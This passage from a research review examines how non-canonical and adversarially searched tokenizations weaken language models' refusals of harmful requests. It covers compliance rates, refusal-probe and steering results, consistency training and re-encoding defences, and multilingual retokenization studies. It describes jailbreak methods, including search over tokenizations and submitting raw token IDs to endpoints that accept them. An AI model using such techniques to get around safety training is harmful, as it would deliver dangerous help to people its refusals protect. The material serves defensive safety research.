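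The earliest results of this kind came from a test of a defence against attacks that append a specially optimized string to a harmful request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) made the tokenizer skip 40% of its merges at random, which cuts text more finely. They also tested this on harmful requests with no attack string, using three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The share of these requests that succeeded rose from 6% to 11% for Vicuna and from 31% to 33% for Guanaco, but fell from 78% to 73% for Falcon. These changes are small and inconsistent in direction, and Falcon rarely refused even with normal tokenization. Jain and colleagues nevertheless suspected that models had learned to refuse only normally tokenized requests. They suggested adding randomly cut text to fine-tuning, which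 others tested three years later.

Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found a clearer effect in small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. The models' accuracy on 15 multiple-choice questions fell gradually as the tokenization moved further from the canonical one, so they still understood much of the text. But they also became more willing to answer harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a response answers such a request, Llama 3's average on one test set rose from 0.02 with canonical tokens to 0.28 with tokenizations chosen to elicit an answer. Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining covers so much text that models learn to recognize a word's meaning even when it is split into tokens in many different ways. Safety training uses far less data, so models may not learn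 to refuse across as many tokenizations.

### The same requests under three tokenizations

Wolf and colleagues measured how much of the effect appears when the token boundaries are random. Their main model was OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful English requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and kept these requests out of all training. They classified the responses with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from Meta. The compliance rate here is the share of responses classified as unsafe.

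| Tokenization of the request | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| Canonical | 0% |
| Random, with 21 to 40 extra tokens | 22.8% |
| Searched | 40.0% |

The searched tokenizations come from a program that looks through the alternatives for one that makes the model more likely to answer. The search had similar results on two other models, raising the compliance rate from 1.0% to 32.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.0% to 38.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The random tokenizations matter more for the question about languages, because nobody designs a language's tokenization to defeat refusals.

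The true rates are probably lower, because the classifier makes mistakes. Wolf and colleagues read 56 responses it had judged unsafe and found that only 39 gave harmful help. The others were refusals, answers to a different question or, in one case, gibberish. If the same proportion applies throughout, the 40.0% becomes about 28% and the 22.8% about 16%. Those 56 responses came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which mistakes in the chat format, including a missing line break, had raised the searched rate to 56.5%. The classifier's mistakes therefore make the effect look larger than it is, but they do not account for all of it.

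The number of extra tokens only roughly indicates how much retokenization harms a model's performance. Wolf and colleagues tested the base version of OLMo 2, before any safety training, and measured how splitting a single token affected its predictions of the text that followed. Across 415 splits in short English sentences, the median split increased the loss by 0.12 nats, and more than a third of the splits reduced it. Yet in one sentence, splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" increased the loss by 4.02 nats.

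Features such as a token's length, its frequency and the position of the cut explained little of this variation. After 20 splits, 75% of the variance in the loss came from differences between sentences, and the rest came from different ways of splitting the same sentence. The same number of extra tokens can therefore do very different amounts of damage to two texts, which a language's average token premium would not show.

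### Probing for the refusal signal

To find out where refusal fails, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations. The refusal probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The topic probe assigns a harmful request to one of six topics, such as fraud or malware. Both read the last chat-format token before the model's answer. The probes learned only from canonical requests, and Wolf and colleagues then applied them unchanged to retokenized ones. These are the accuracies on 63 harmful requests that the probes had not seen:

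| Tokenization of the request | Refusal probe | Topic probe |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 1.000 | 0.762 |
| Random, cut as finely as the searched ones | 0.603 | 0.571 |
| Searched | 0.317 | 0.587 |

Under the search, the refusal probe labels 68% of harmful requests as harmless, while the topic probe is at least as accurate as under random retokenization. Always guessing the most common topic would give an accuracy of 0.35. The model still represents what the request is about, but the signal that normally leads to a refusal is mostly missing.

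The search causes this selective loss, since random retokenization lowers the accuracy of both probes. Wolf and colleagues also ran a search against the topic probe, using the earlier version of the experiment. This search made the topic probe fail on 36 of the 49 requests it had classified correctly, and it affected the refusal probe no more than random retokenization did. The refusal signal is therefore not the only one that a search can suppress.

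Wolf and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal is absent and has not just moved to a direction the original probe would miss. Their evidence is that a newly fitted probe did no better on the original model. But both probes were trained on the same model's activations on canonical requests, so their results were bound to be similar. Testing whether the information survives in another form would require a probe trained on retokenized requests.

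The steering test gives firmer evidence about the later steps. Wolf and colleagues computed the refusal direction from canonical requests and added it to the model's activations while the model answered the 80 requests for which the search had succeeded. The model refused 79% of them, and its compliance rate fell from 100% to 5%. Adding a random direction of the same size only reduced compliance to 92.5%. The model can still turn the refusal signal into a refusal, but the retokenized request produces too little of that signal.

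The same direction made the model refuse 55% of harmless requests in the earlier version of the experiment, so it would not work as a defence. For the same reason, the test does not show that the model still recognizes the harm in a retokenized request.

Ordinary refusal tests would not reveal which requests are vulnerable, because how firmly the model refused the canonical version of a request did not predict whether the search would succeed. The AUC was 0.485, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction.

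### Random boundaries in prompts and in answers

Random token boundaries affect training differently in the prompt than in the answer. Wolf and colleagues prove a proposition about each case.

For the answer, suppose that training presents each text x as a tokenization t, drawn at random from a distribution q. The model's probability for t is the probability of the text multiplied by the probability of that way of cutting it:

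p(t) = p(x) × p(t | x)

Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the random draws gives

average loss on tokens = average loss on text + entropy of q + KL(q ‖ the model's own distribution over tokenizations)

The KL term falls to zero if the model's probabilities for the tokenizations of each text match q. The entropy term depends only on q, so training can't reduce it. In the toy vocabulary, "cat" has three tokenizations. If training uses each equally often, the entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A model that assigns probability 1 to "cat" as the next word still incurs that loss, because the tokenization is random. With canonical answers, the entropy is zero.

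For the prompt, suppose that the model reads a random tokenization t of a prompt z and must produce a canonical answer x. The choice of t depends only on the text of the prompt, so it carries no information about the answer beyond what the text already contains. The loss then has three parts:

average loss = uncertainty about x given z + KL(true answers to z ‖ the model's answers to t) + loss from any probability on non-canonical answers

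The second and third parts are zero when the model gives the same correct distribution of answers for every tokenization of the prompt and writes those answers in their canonical tokenization. The minimum is then the uncertainty about the answer itself, as in ordinary training.

An ideal model could therefore ignore token boundaries in prompts without making worse predictions. Ordinary training doesn't teach this, because it uses only the canonical tokenization of each prompt and doesn't determine how the model behaves on the others. The proofs concern the best achievable loss, so they do not guarantee that a small model will stay accurate when developers fine-tune it briefly on retokenized prompts.

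The predicted difference between prompts and answers appeared in practice. StochasTok, a method that randomly splits tokens in both prompts and answers, reduced compliance with searched requests to 4.5% at its strongest setting, but 42% of the tokens the resulting model wrote were non-canonical. When Wolf and colleagues retokenized only the prompts, the share of non-canonical tokens in the model's output stayed below 0.1%.

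### Consistency training

These results suggest a remedy that Wolf and colleagues call consistency training, which trains a model to respond to a retokenized prompt as the original model responds to the same prompt in its canonical tokenization. For each prompt, the program draws eight random tokenizations, which average 3.62 times as many tokens as the canonical one. A frozen copy of the original model answers the canonical version. The model in training then receives the retokenized versions, and the program measures how far its behaviour departs from the frozen copy's.

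One version measures the departure in the model's output. It adds up the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in the answer. Another version compares the two models' activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, and needs no answer. In both, the loss for a prompt is

loss = (canonical term + the two largest of the eight retokenized terms) / 3

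The canonical term keeps the model's normal behaviour roughly unchanged. Using only the two largest terms saves computation, and Wolf and colleagues found no sign that it affected robustness. Neither version requires examples of refusals. About 28% of the training mixture was harmful requests. The original model already refused these in canonical form, so training could extend those refusals to other tokenizations.

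The table compares these methods with three alternatives on OLMo-2-7B. Wolf and colleagues ran a new search against each model. The second column gives the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The last three columns give accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and instruction following (IFEval). Accuracy is a percentage for the original model and a change in percentage points for the others.

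| Training | Compliance with searched requests | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.0% | 6.5% | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Imitating the original model on canonical prompts | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| StochasTok, mild setting | 20.5% | 10.8% | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Standard fine-tuning on retokenized prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
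| Consistency training on outputs (KL) | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Consistency training on activations | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |

Standard fine-tuning on retokenized prompts, which trained the model to refuse harmful ones, protected it as well as consistency training did but reduced accuracy more. It also seems to cause far more refusals of safe prompts, but that comparison depends heavily on chance because it rests on a single training run. The model refused 23.5% of safe prompts in that run, and 9.2% and 11.0% in two further runs.

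Harmful requests in the training mixture were essential. When Wolf and colleagues ran the KL version on harmless prompts alone, compliance with searched requests fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%. This training made the model less sensitive to token boundaries in general, cutting the distance between the final-layer activations for retokenized harmful requests and those for their canonical versions by about three quarters. But the refusal probe's accuracy under the search barely changed, from 0.317 for the original model to 0.333, while training on the full mixture raised it to 0.921. A model can thus become better at reading text split into small tokens without becoming much more likely to refuse harmful requests in that form.

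Training on harmful requests alone instead made the model refuse 46.5% of ordinary instructions. Random retokenization protected the model well only when it split text about as finely as the search did. With a milder version that increased the token count by 28%, compliance was still 16.5%.

Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its refusals in a way that standard tests would miss. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 on harmless instructions, using canonical tokens and the dataset's own answers, and its compliance with searched requests rose from 40% to 50%. A lighter form of fine-tuning that repeated canonical prompts raised it to 49%. The fine-tuned models they checked still refused at least 97% of the same harmful requests when given them in canonical tokens.

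Using more retokenizations of each prompt did not make up for having fewer distinct prompts. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B with the KL version, cutting the number of distinct prompts to an eighth, which left 40 harmful requests instead of 320. They ran the training once with the usual eight retokenizations per prompt and once with 64. The run with 64 had as many distinct token sequences as the full run.

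| Training prompts | Retokenizations per prompt | Compliance, AdvBench | Compliance, WildJailbreak | GSM8K change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 2.2% | 16.1% | −7.5 |
| One eighth | 8 | 6.0% | 17.8% | −15.9 |
| One eighth | 64 | 20.6% | 39.9% | −25.9 |

On WildJailbreak, a separate set of harmful requests, the original model complied with 32.4% of requests under the search. The extra retokenizations made the model less safe and less accurate. A version that compared activations over the answer as well as at the end of the prompt depended much less on the number of prompts. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that retokenizing a small set of safety examples is unlikely to substitute for having more examples.

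### Spelling noise and other attacks

The protection extended to spelling errors, which the training had never included. Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request and let the tokenizer process the result normally. The original model's compliance rate rose from 0% to 19.5%. The rate was 0% after consistency training on outputs and 1.0% after consistency training on activations. The model trained on harmless prompts alone complied more often than the original, at 26.5%.

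This transfer fits the suggestion in *Broken Tokens?* that models read unfamiliar token sequences as misspelled text. A misspelling changes the text as well as its tokens, so the 19.5% does not measure the effect of token boundaries alone. But training that varied only the boundaries almost eliminated it, which suggests that much of the problem came from the fragments that misspelled words break into. The trained models refused ordinary instructions with the same noise as often as before, so they had not learned to refuse everything with errors in it. However, refusals of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones rose by 6.4 percentage points after training on outputs.

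Consistency training on outputs did not reliably protect against other attacks. Under attacks that append a string of text found by search, it raised the compliance rate from 65.5% to 81.6% in OLMo 2 and from 46.5% to 73.5% in Gemma 3, but lowered it from 41.0% to 22.5% in Llama. Consistency training on activations lowered the rate in all three models, to 45.5% in OLMo 2, 24.5% in Gemma 3 and 17.0% in Llama.

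The Gemma figure is less encouraging than it looks, because 41% of the trained model's responses in that test were degenerate text, such as one token repeated over and over. Wolf and colleagues counted these responses as safe, although the classifier had judged many of them unsafe. Without that correction, the rate would be 64.0%. The correction is reasonable, since degenerate text doesn't help anyone do harm, but a model that produces so much of it is badly damaged. The same training lowered Gemma's score on arithmetic problems by 54 percentage points and Llama's score on general knowledge by 29 points. The version with the broadest protection also did the most damage to the smaller models.

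### Who controls the tokens, and re-encoding as a defence

To retokenize a request, the sender has to give the model token IDs (the numbers of its vocabulary entries) instead of text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but hosted services usually accept only text and tokenize it themselves, according to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models against attacks. OpenAI, however, documents an endpoint that accepts lists of tokens, and names three older models for it. Where a service accepts token IDs, random retokenization is already effective, so the sender doesn't need to see the model's probabilities or run a search.

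The simplest defence is to convert incoming tokens back into text and tokenize them again, so that the model always receives the canonical sequence. Geh and colleagues say that this solves the problem completely if every token has its own string, but they count 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2's vocabulary, 121,995 in OLMo 2's and 309,862 in Llama 3's.

These duplicates matter less for safety than one would expect from the counts. Re-encoding produces the canonical sequence whichever of two identical-looking tokens the sender used. It discards the sender's choice between them, which could matter to someone with a legitimate reason to work with tokens. Many of the pairs are probably fragments of multi-byte characters, which decode to the same placeholder when decoded alone. Fewer than 800 such fragments would account for all of Llama 3's pairs. The fragments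 still form the right characters if the service decodes the whole message at once.

Many inference engines already re-encode the whole list of messages by default at every call, according to LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running models. LMSYS considers this a hazard because the model's own earlier output can come back as different tokens. As a result, according to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a program that trains agents may train the model on a token sequence that the model did not produce. vLLM's developers therefore added an option to their inference engine that returns the exact token IDs. Developers can use these IDs for training and still re-encode messages from outside users.

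Re-encoding can't protect open-weight models, since whoever runs the model can skip it. Geh and colleagues argue that a full solution may require safety training to begin during pretraining. Consistency training takes less compute and also changes the model itself, though users of an open-weight model could fine-tune it again.

### From recut English to other languages

Re-encoding does not change the tokens of text in a language such as Khmer, because its many small tokens are already the canonical ones. Whether the English results apply to such a language depends on why retokenization weakens refusals. A retokenized English request has more tokens than usual, and the model has almost never seen that token sequence. A canonically tokenized Khmer request also has many tokens, but the model has seen Khmer split this way throughout pretraining.

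Consistency training helps to separate these two explanations. Requests were still split into just as many small tokens, but compliance fell to about 2%. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore refuse requests split this way, provided that its training included harmful requests in that form. This points to unfamiliarity with the token sequences as the main cause, and that depends on the training data.

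The model trained on harmless retokenized prompts is perhaps the closest parallel to a language with ordinary training text but no safety examples, though 700 steps of fine-tuning on English are very different from pretraining on another language. It had practiced reading the fragments and had learned to refuse the same requests in canonically tokenized English, but it still complied with 31.5% of the requests when their tokenizations were chosen by search. This suggests that splitting a request into small fragments may make it look less like the English safety examples, and that the amount of safety data in the language may determine whether the model learns to refuse it anyway.

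Evidence from inside models is harder to compare because the studies use different measures. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that in six low-resource languages, including Khmer and Burmese, harmfulness stays readable in a model's activations but scores lower. The refusal probe of Wolf and colleagues, by contrast, falls below chance under the search. Aziz and colleagues tested whether harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, while Wolf and colleagues tested whether harmful requests score above a fixed threshold. If every score fell by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same but the threshold test would fail, so the underlying change could be similar in both cases.

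Protection learned in English may also be weaker on unfamiliar text. Consistency training on outputs removed 73% of OLMo 2's sensitivity to token boundaries on new instructions similar to those in training, but only 34% to 41% on encyclopedia prose, code and arithmetic problems. Wolf and colleagues did not test other languages.

A direct test would retokenize harmful requests in several languages and compare how quickly refusals decline as the number of extra tokens grows. Researchers have measured accuracy this way across languages, but apparently not refusals. Ideally, the test would also include larger models than the ones Wolf and colleagues used, which have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, because larger models may have learned more about how their tokens are spelled.

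## Accuracy experiments across languages and across tokenizers

Researchers have retokenized text in many languages, which isolates the tokenizer's effect well, but they measured accuracy and did not count refusals. Other experiments compare models that differ only in their tokenizers, or give a trained model a new vocabulary. These also measure accuracy, so applying any of the results to safety training requires a further inference.

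### How models read retokenized English

Chat models understand most English text even when it is split into unfamiliar tokens. *Broken Tokens?* reports how much of their usual score three models kept on 20 benchmarks when the text was split at random into finer tokens than the canonical ones, and when every character was a separate token.

| Model | Score kept, random tokens | Score kept, single characters |
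|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages are inflated because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On one set of hard science questions, random retokenization lowered OLMo 2's accuracy from 77.0% to 39.6%, so it kept 51% of its score. But guessing among four answers would give about 25%, so OLMo 2 kept only 28% of its margin over guessing.

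A different tokenization occasionally improves accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right instead raised Llama's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%.

One explanation for this tolerance is that models have an internal vocabulary of words and can match token sequences to it, including sequences absent from training. *Broken Tokens?* cites Feucht and colleagues (2024) and Kaplan and colleagues (2025) for this view. In its own tests, Llama-3.1-8B recovered the words but confused unusual tokenization with misspelling. The base model repeated retokenized words correctly 90.8% of the time, and the chat model 92.0%. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other was only retokenized, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to chance.

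A model can recover the words in a prompt and still fail to produce a sensible answer. Base models responded to character-level prompts with garbled text, and instruction tuning mostly fixed this. After ordinary instruction tuning, 79% of the words in a small Llama model's output were common English words, compared with 7% when the training left out the chat format that separates the request from the answer. A base model probably treats the prompt as misspelled text and continues in the same style, while a chat model has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

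The stage of training that teaches models to refuse also teaches them to answer garbled requests, which could work against safety. If answering extends to unfamiliar tokens more readily than refusing does, models will comply with more harmful requests written in those tokens. This would fit the results of Geh and colleagues.

### Retokenization in 27 languages

English is an easy case because it makes up much of the vocabulary and most of the training text. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. The tests covered six tasks, including mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge, and used five tokenizations of each prompt, drawn at random from all the valid ones. The system prompt and the chat format's special tokens were left unchanged. The drops below are relative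 to each model's canonical score.

| Model | Average canonical score | Drop, random tokens | Drop, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's drop is nearly twice the 12.3% that *Broken Tokens?* found for the same model in English. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and different kinds of random tokenization. *Broken Tokens?* only split canonical tokens, while Ghosh and Jyothi also let a new token span parts of two canonical tokens. Larger models lost less accuracy. On reading comprehension, the drop was 14.6% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 10.8% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

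Retokenized prompts usually contain more tokens, and the extra length might explain the loss of accuracy. To test this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science questions with tokenizations almost as long as the canonical ones. They conclude that the gap largely persists, but their figures support a weaker claim. When the number of tokens rose by no more than 5%, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 percentage points over the 24 languages they list. With unrestricted random tokens it fell by about 6.5 points, assuming that the model was Qwen3-8B, as its canonical scores suggest. Moving the token boundaries therefore lowers accuracy even with little extra length, but more than half of the loss appears only when the text is also split into more tokens.

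Even at nearly equal length, Hungarian lost 7.8 points and Arabic 5.3, while English lost 0.1, Chinese lost 0.2 and French gained 0.4.

Ghosh and Jyothi attribute much of this variation to fertility, the number of tokens a tokenizer normally produces per word. The higher a language's fertility, the more accuracy drops under other tokenizations. They tested this by comparing questions within a language, not by comparing languages. Their statistical model predicts whether a language model will answer a retokenized question correctly, based on whether it answered the canonical version correctly and how many tokens per word that version had. In English, each additional 0.1 tokens per word lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 11%. They fitted the same statistical model for only three other languages. The effect was almost as strong in Chinese, where tokens per word is a doubtful measure,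 but only about an eighth as strong in Basque and Italian.

The comparison between languages is harder to interpret. As the tokens became finer, Gemma's accuracy fell steeply in Basque and Croatian, but also in Dutch and Swedish, which have plenty of text online. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of a language's share of the vocabulary from that of its share of the training data. Their design isolates the tokenizer's effect within each language, but the amount of data could still explain why accuracy falls more in one language than in another.

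### Languages already cut almost into characters

The main analysis leaves out nine languages: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, so it can hardly be split further. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid tokenizations under Qwen's vocabulary and about 10⁶⁰ under Gemma's. Many Armenian sentences have only one under Qwen's. Llama does not officially support any of the nine languages, so only Gemma could have provided a meaningful result.

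Ghosh and Jyothi report science-question scores for seven of them separately. These are the averages:

| Model | Canonical | Random tokens | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 43.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.9% | 46.3% | 40.9% |

Qwen loses little accuracy when its text is split into characters, because it learned these languages from tokens that were already nearly that small. This makes it look robust in them, although it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly even with canonical tokens. The rule that finer canonical tokens mean greater sensitivity therefore does not hold when those tokens are already close to single characters.

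A retokenization test measures the effect of splitting text into different tokens from the ones a model learned with, but not any harm from having learned with very small tokens. It is therefore least informative about the languages in which a tokenizer effect on safety would be most worrying. Qwen's low starting scores don't show whether small tokens harmed learning, since they could come from its tokenizer, a lack of training text, or both.

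### Training on varied tokenizations

If models perform worse on unfamiliar tokens, training on many tokenizations should help, and training in English might be enough to improve results in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this by fine-tuning on 1,116 English science questions, adjusting only a small set of added weights. In some runs, the training data included 30 copies of each question, either all with the canonical tokenization or with a planned range of tokenizations from canonical to single characters. They then tested the model in all the benchmark's languages.

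| Training | Canonical | Random tokens | Single characters | Relative drop, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 copies, varied tokens | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

English training carried over, raising average accuracy on randomly retokenized questions by 3.0 points. But it raised canonical accuracy by 3.5 points, so the relative drop from retokenization hardly changed. Most of the improvement on retokenized questions came from practice with the questions, since training on ten identical canonical copies of each one produced 1.9 of the 3.0 points. Varied tokens added about one point at most, although Ghosh and Jyothi credit the gains to exposure to multiple tokenizations.

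More extensive training almost closed the gap in English. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered 94.0% correctly, but random retokenization lowered its accuracy by 29.8 points. They then trained it with StochasTok, showing it each of 10,000 examples in ten random tokenizations. With half as many random splits as the text had tokens, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points from 94.8% on the canonical tokenization.

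The model was trained on the same kind of question, in the same language, as in the test, which probably explains much of the contrast with the multilingual result. For the same reason, although the canonical score seems to show no harm, it is weak evidence about other abilities, which StochasTok damaged in the tests by Wolf and colleagues.

Smaller interventions helped less. Steger and colleagues found that using random splits only in pretraining gave a 50-million-parameter model mild protection, and that adding them in fine-tuning gave it more. They also tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama without changing its weights, by putting ten solved examples in the prompt. Retokenizing those examples raised accuracy on retokenized science questions from 71.3% to 75.2%, recovering a little over half of the accuracy lost to retokenization.

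### From accuracy to refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to understand the request, recognize that it is harmful and turn that recognition into a refusal. Accuracy tests measure the first step. The other two steps may weaken along with it, in the same languages and to a similar degree, but apparently no one has tested this outside English.

Wolf and colleagues found that, in English, a model can get better at reading text split into small pieces without refusing many more harmful requests written that way. High accuracy on such text in another language would therefore not show that a model reliably refuses harmful requests in that language.

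A loss of accuracy does not show that a model has become more dangerous. A model that misreads a harmful request may fail to refuse it but give a useless answer. Whether that answer counts as compliance depends on the scoring rule, and automatic classifiers sometimes count it.

OLMo-2-7B appears in both sets of English experiments, so its losses in accuracy and refusals can be roughly compared. Random retokenization reduced its benchmark performance by about 27% and, in the tests by Wolf and colleagues, raised its compliance rate by roughly 16 to 23 percentage points. The two tests split text to different degrees, but the results don't suggest that this model's refusals are much more fragile than its accuracy when token boundaries are random. OLMo 2 was also the least tolerant of retokenization among the three models in *Broken Tokens?*, so its refusals may suffer more than those of other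 models.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

To learn how a model would have turned out with a different tokenizer from the start, which retokenization cannot show, researchers have to train several models that are otherwise alike. For *TokSuite* (2025), Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues trained fourteen, each with about a billion parameters, not counting those tied to the vocabulary. They took the tokenizers from existing models, including GPT-4o, Qwen3 and ByT5, a Google model that works on raw bytes. All fourteen had the same architecture and training mix of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, and any token that appeared in more than one vocabulary started with the same embedding in each.

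The models also differed in size and in how much text they were trained on, and both differences were hard to avoid. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, which is 100 gigabytes of text for the ByT5 tokenizer but 471 for Gemma 2's. Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain the differences in robustness. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* that a larger vocabulary also adds parameters, so the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion total parameters.

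The robustness test used simple questions that nearly all the models could answer. Native speakers altered them with realistic changes such as typing errors, missing accents and spelling mistakes, which change the tokens as well as the text. The average relative drop in accuracy ranged from 17% for TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer with only 32,000 entries built from English text, to 27% for Mistral's Tekken. Noise such as typing errors reduced accuracy by 15% in English and 21% in the other languages.

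ByT5 split text into the smallest pieces in all five languages, yet its average drop of 22% was among the lowest. Very small tokens therefore do not make a model fragile if it was trained with them from the start. A typing error changes one or two bytes for such a model, whereas a subword tokenizer may split the whole word differently. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that consistency helps TokenMonster by limiting the number of token sequences that can represent the same word. Neither fertility nor vocabulary size explained the differences.

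This fits the retokenization results, in which unfamiliar tokens do more damage than small ones. But *TokSuite* used 15 billion tokens of training text for each of its four non-English languages, so it cannot show what happens when a language has both small tokens and little data, as is usual for Khmer or Amharic. Its models are also base models without safety training, so there are no refusals to measure.

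The choice of tokenizer changes scores on ordinary benchmarks by a few points. Lopardo and colleagues found that the best and worst *TokSuite* models differed by 4.5 points, averaged over the five languages. They also trained small single-language models for English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese, varying the vocabulary's size and how it was built. They adjusted the amount of text for the number of bytes each script needs, so that each language had comparable content. However, they could not find enough Urdu text for the larger models, and they trained no larger Amharic model. Within each language and model size, the tokenizer changed average scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points. None of the 29 tokenizer measures they examined reliably predicted which model would do better.

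*Parallel Tokenizers* (Al Kautsar and Koto, 2025) directly reduced the number of tokens in low-resource languages. The study trained two encoders, models that classify text instead of writing it, on thirteen such languages. One used a shared tokenizer. The other used a separate tokenizer for each language and gave words with the same meaning the same vocabulary number, so that "eat" in English and "ci" in Hausa share one entry. With the separate tokenizers, average fertility fell from 1.89 to 1.57 tokens per word, and the average score on four classification datasets rose from 62.2 to 63.2.

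Hate speech detection is the task closest to recognizing a harmful request, and its score rose only from 69.6 to 69.8, well within the variation between training runs. The one-point average gain may not come from shorter sequences, because the second model also shared word meanings across languages, received a label for the language of each text and was trained with twice the learning rate.

### New vocabularies for trained models

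Training a model from scratch to improve its tokenizer is expensive, so developers often change the vocabulary of a finished model. *TokAlign++* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the whole vocabulary. It matches each new token with the most similar old one and copies that token's parameters. Training then continues, first on the parameters tied to the vocabulary and then on the entire model. In tests on 15 languages, the new vocabulary improved text compression by 47.6% on average, and as few as 1,000 training steps restored the model's original performance.

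Any such method changes both the tokens and the model's weights. A fair test therefore needs a second copy of the model, trained on the same text with the old tokenizer. *Optimizing LLMs for Italian* (2025) includes this comparison for versions of Mistral and Llama, though its subject is efficiency in Italian, not safety.

*Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a safety test. It covers seven languages that tokenizers split into many small tokens, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. Yamaguchi and colleagues added 10,000 tokens for one language at a time to chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then continued training on ordinary text in that language. The models generated text in the new languages two to six times as fast, but became worse at following instructions. To repair this, Yamaguchi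 and colleagues developed ElChat, which blends the adapted model's weights with the original model's and restores the original weights of the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

Three translated tests measured safety in the new languages. One counts correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The other two measure how often the model assigns a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a hateful one. ElChat scored higher than the original chat model on all three, by as much as 20 points. Adding the vocabulary without the repair also raised most scores, but it lowered one model's accuracy on the misconception test by 14 points.

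None of these tests includes a harmful request that the model should refuse. A model could choose harmless sentences and avoid misconceptions but still explain how to commit a crime. Better scores may also reflect better command of the language, which the extra training text would bring with or without new tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained versions on the same text with the old vocabulary, but used them as a reference for the same kinds of tests.

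Adapting a model to a new vocabulary also carries a risk that has little to do with fertility. Without the step that restores the special tokens, Llama's score on an English instruction-following test fell from 47% to 39%, and its score on arithmetic problems fell from 58% to 37%. Researchers measure the refusal direction at chat-format tokens. If continued training disturbs those tokens, a model could stop refusing harmful requests in every language, including English, even though the new vocabulary splits the target language into fewer tokens.

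No published study appears to have measured refusals of harmful requests before and after a vocabulary change. Such a study would need a second copy of the model, given the same training but with the old tokenizer, even more than an accuracy study does, because ordinary training can weaken refusals even when the tokenizer stays the same. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-3-1B on harmless data in various languages sharply raised its compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, while its compliance with ordinary requests hardly changed.

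## Experiments that change the script and keep the language

Many languages are written in more than one script. Hindi speakers often type in Latin letters, and Serbian speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic. Rewriting a request in the other script replaces nearly every token but keeps the language and meaning the same, and it doesn't require retraining the model. This comes close to isolating the effect of tokenization, and researchers have tried it with harmful requests in many languages besides English. However, models are usually trained on far more text in one script than in the other, so a change in the model's response may reflect the amount of training data rather than tokenization.

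### Token counts follow the familiar script

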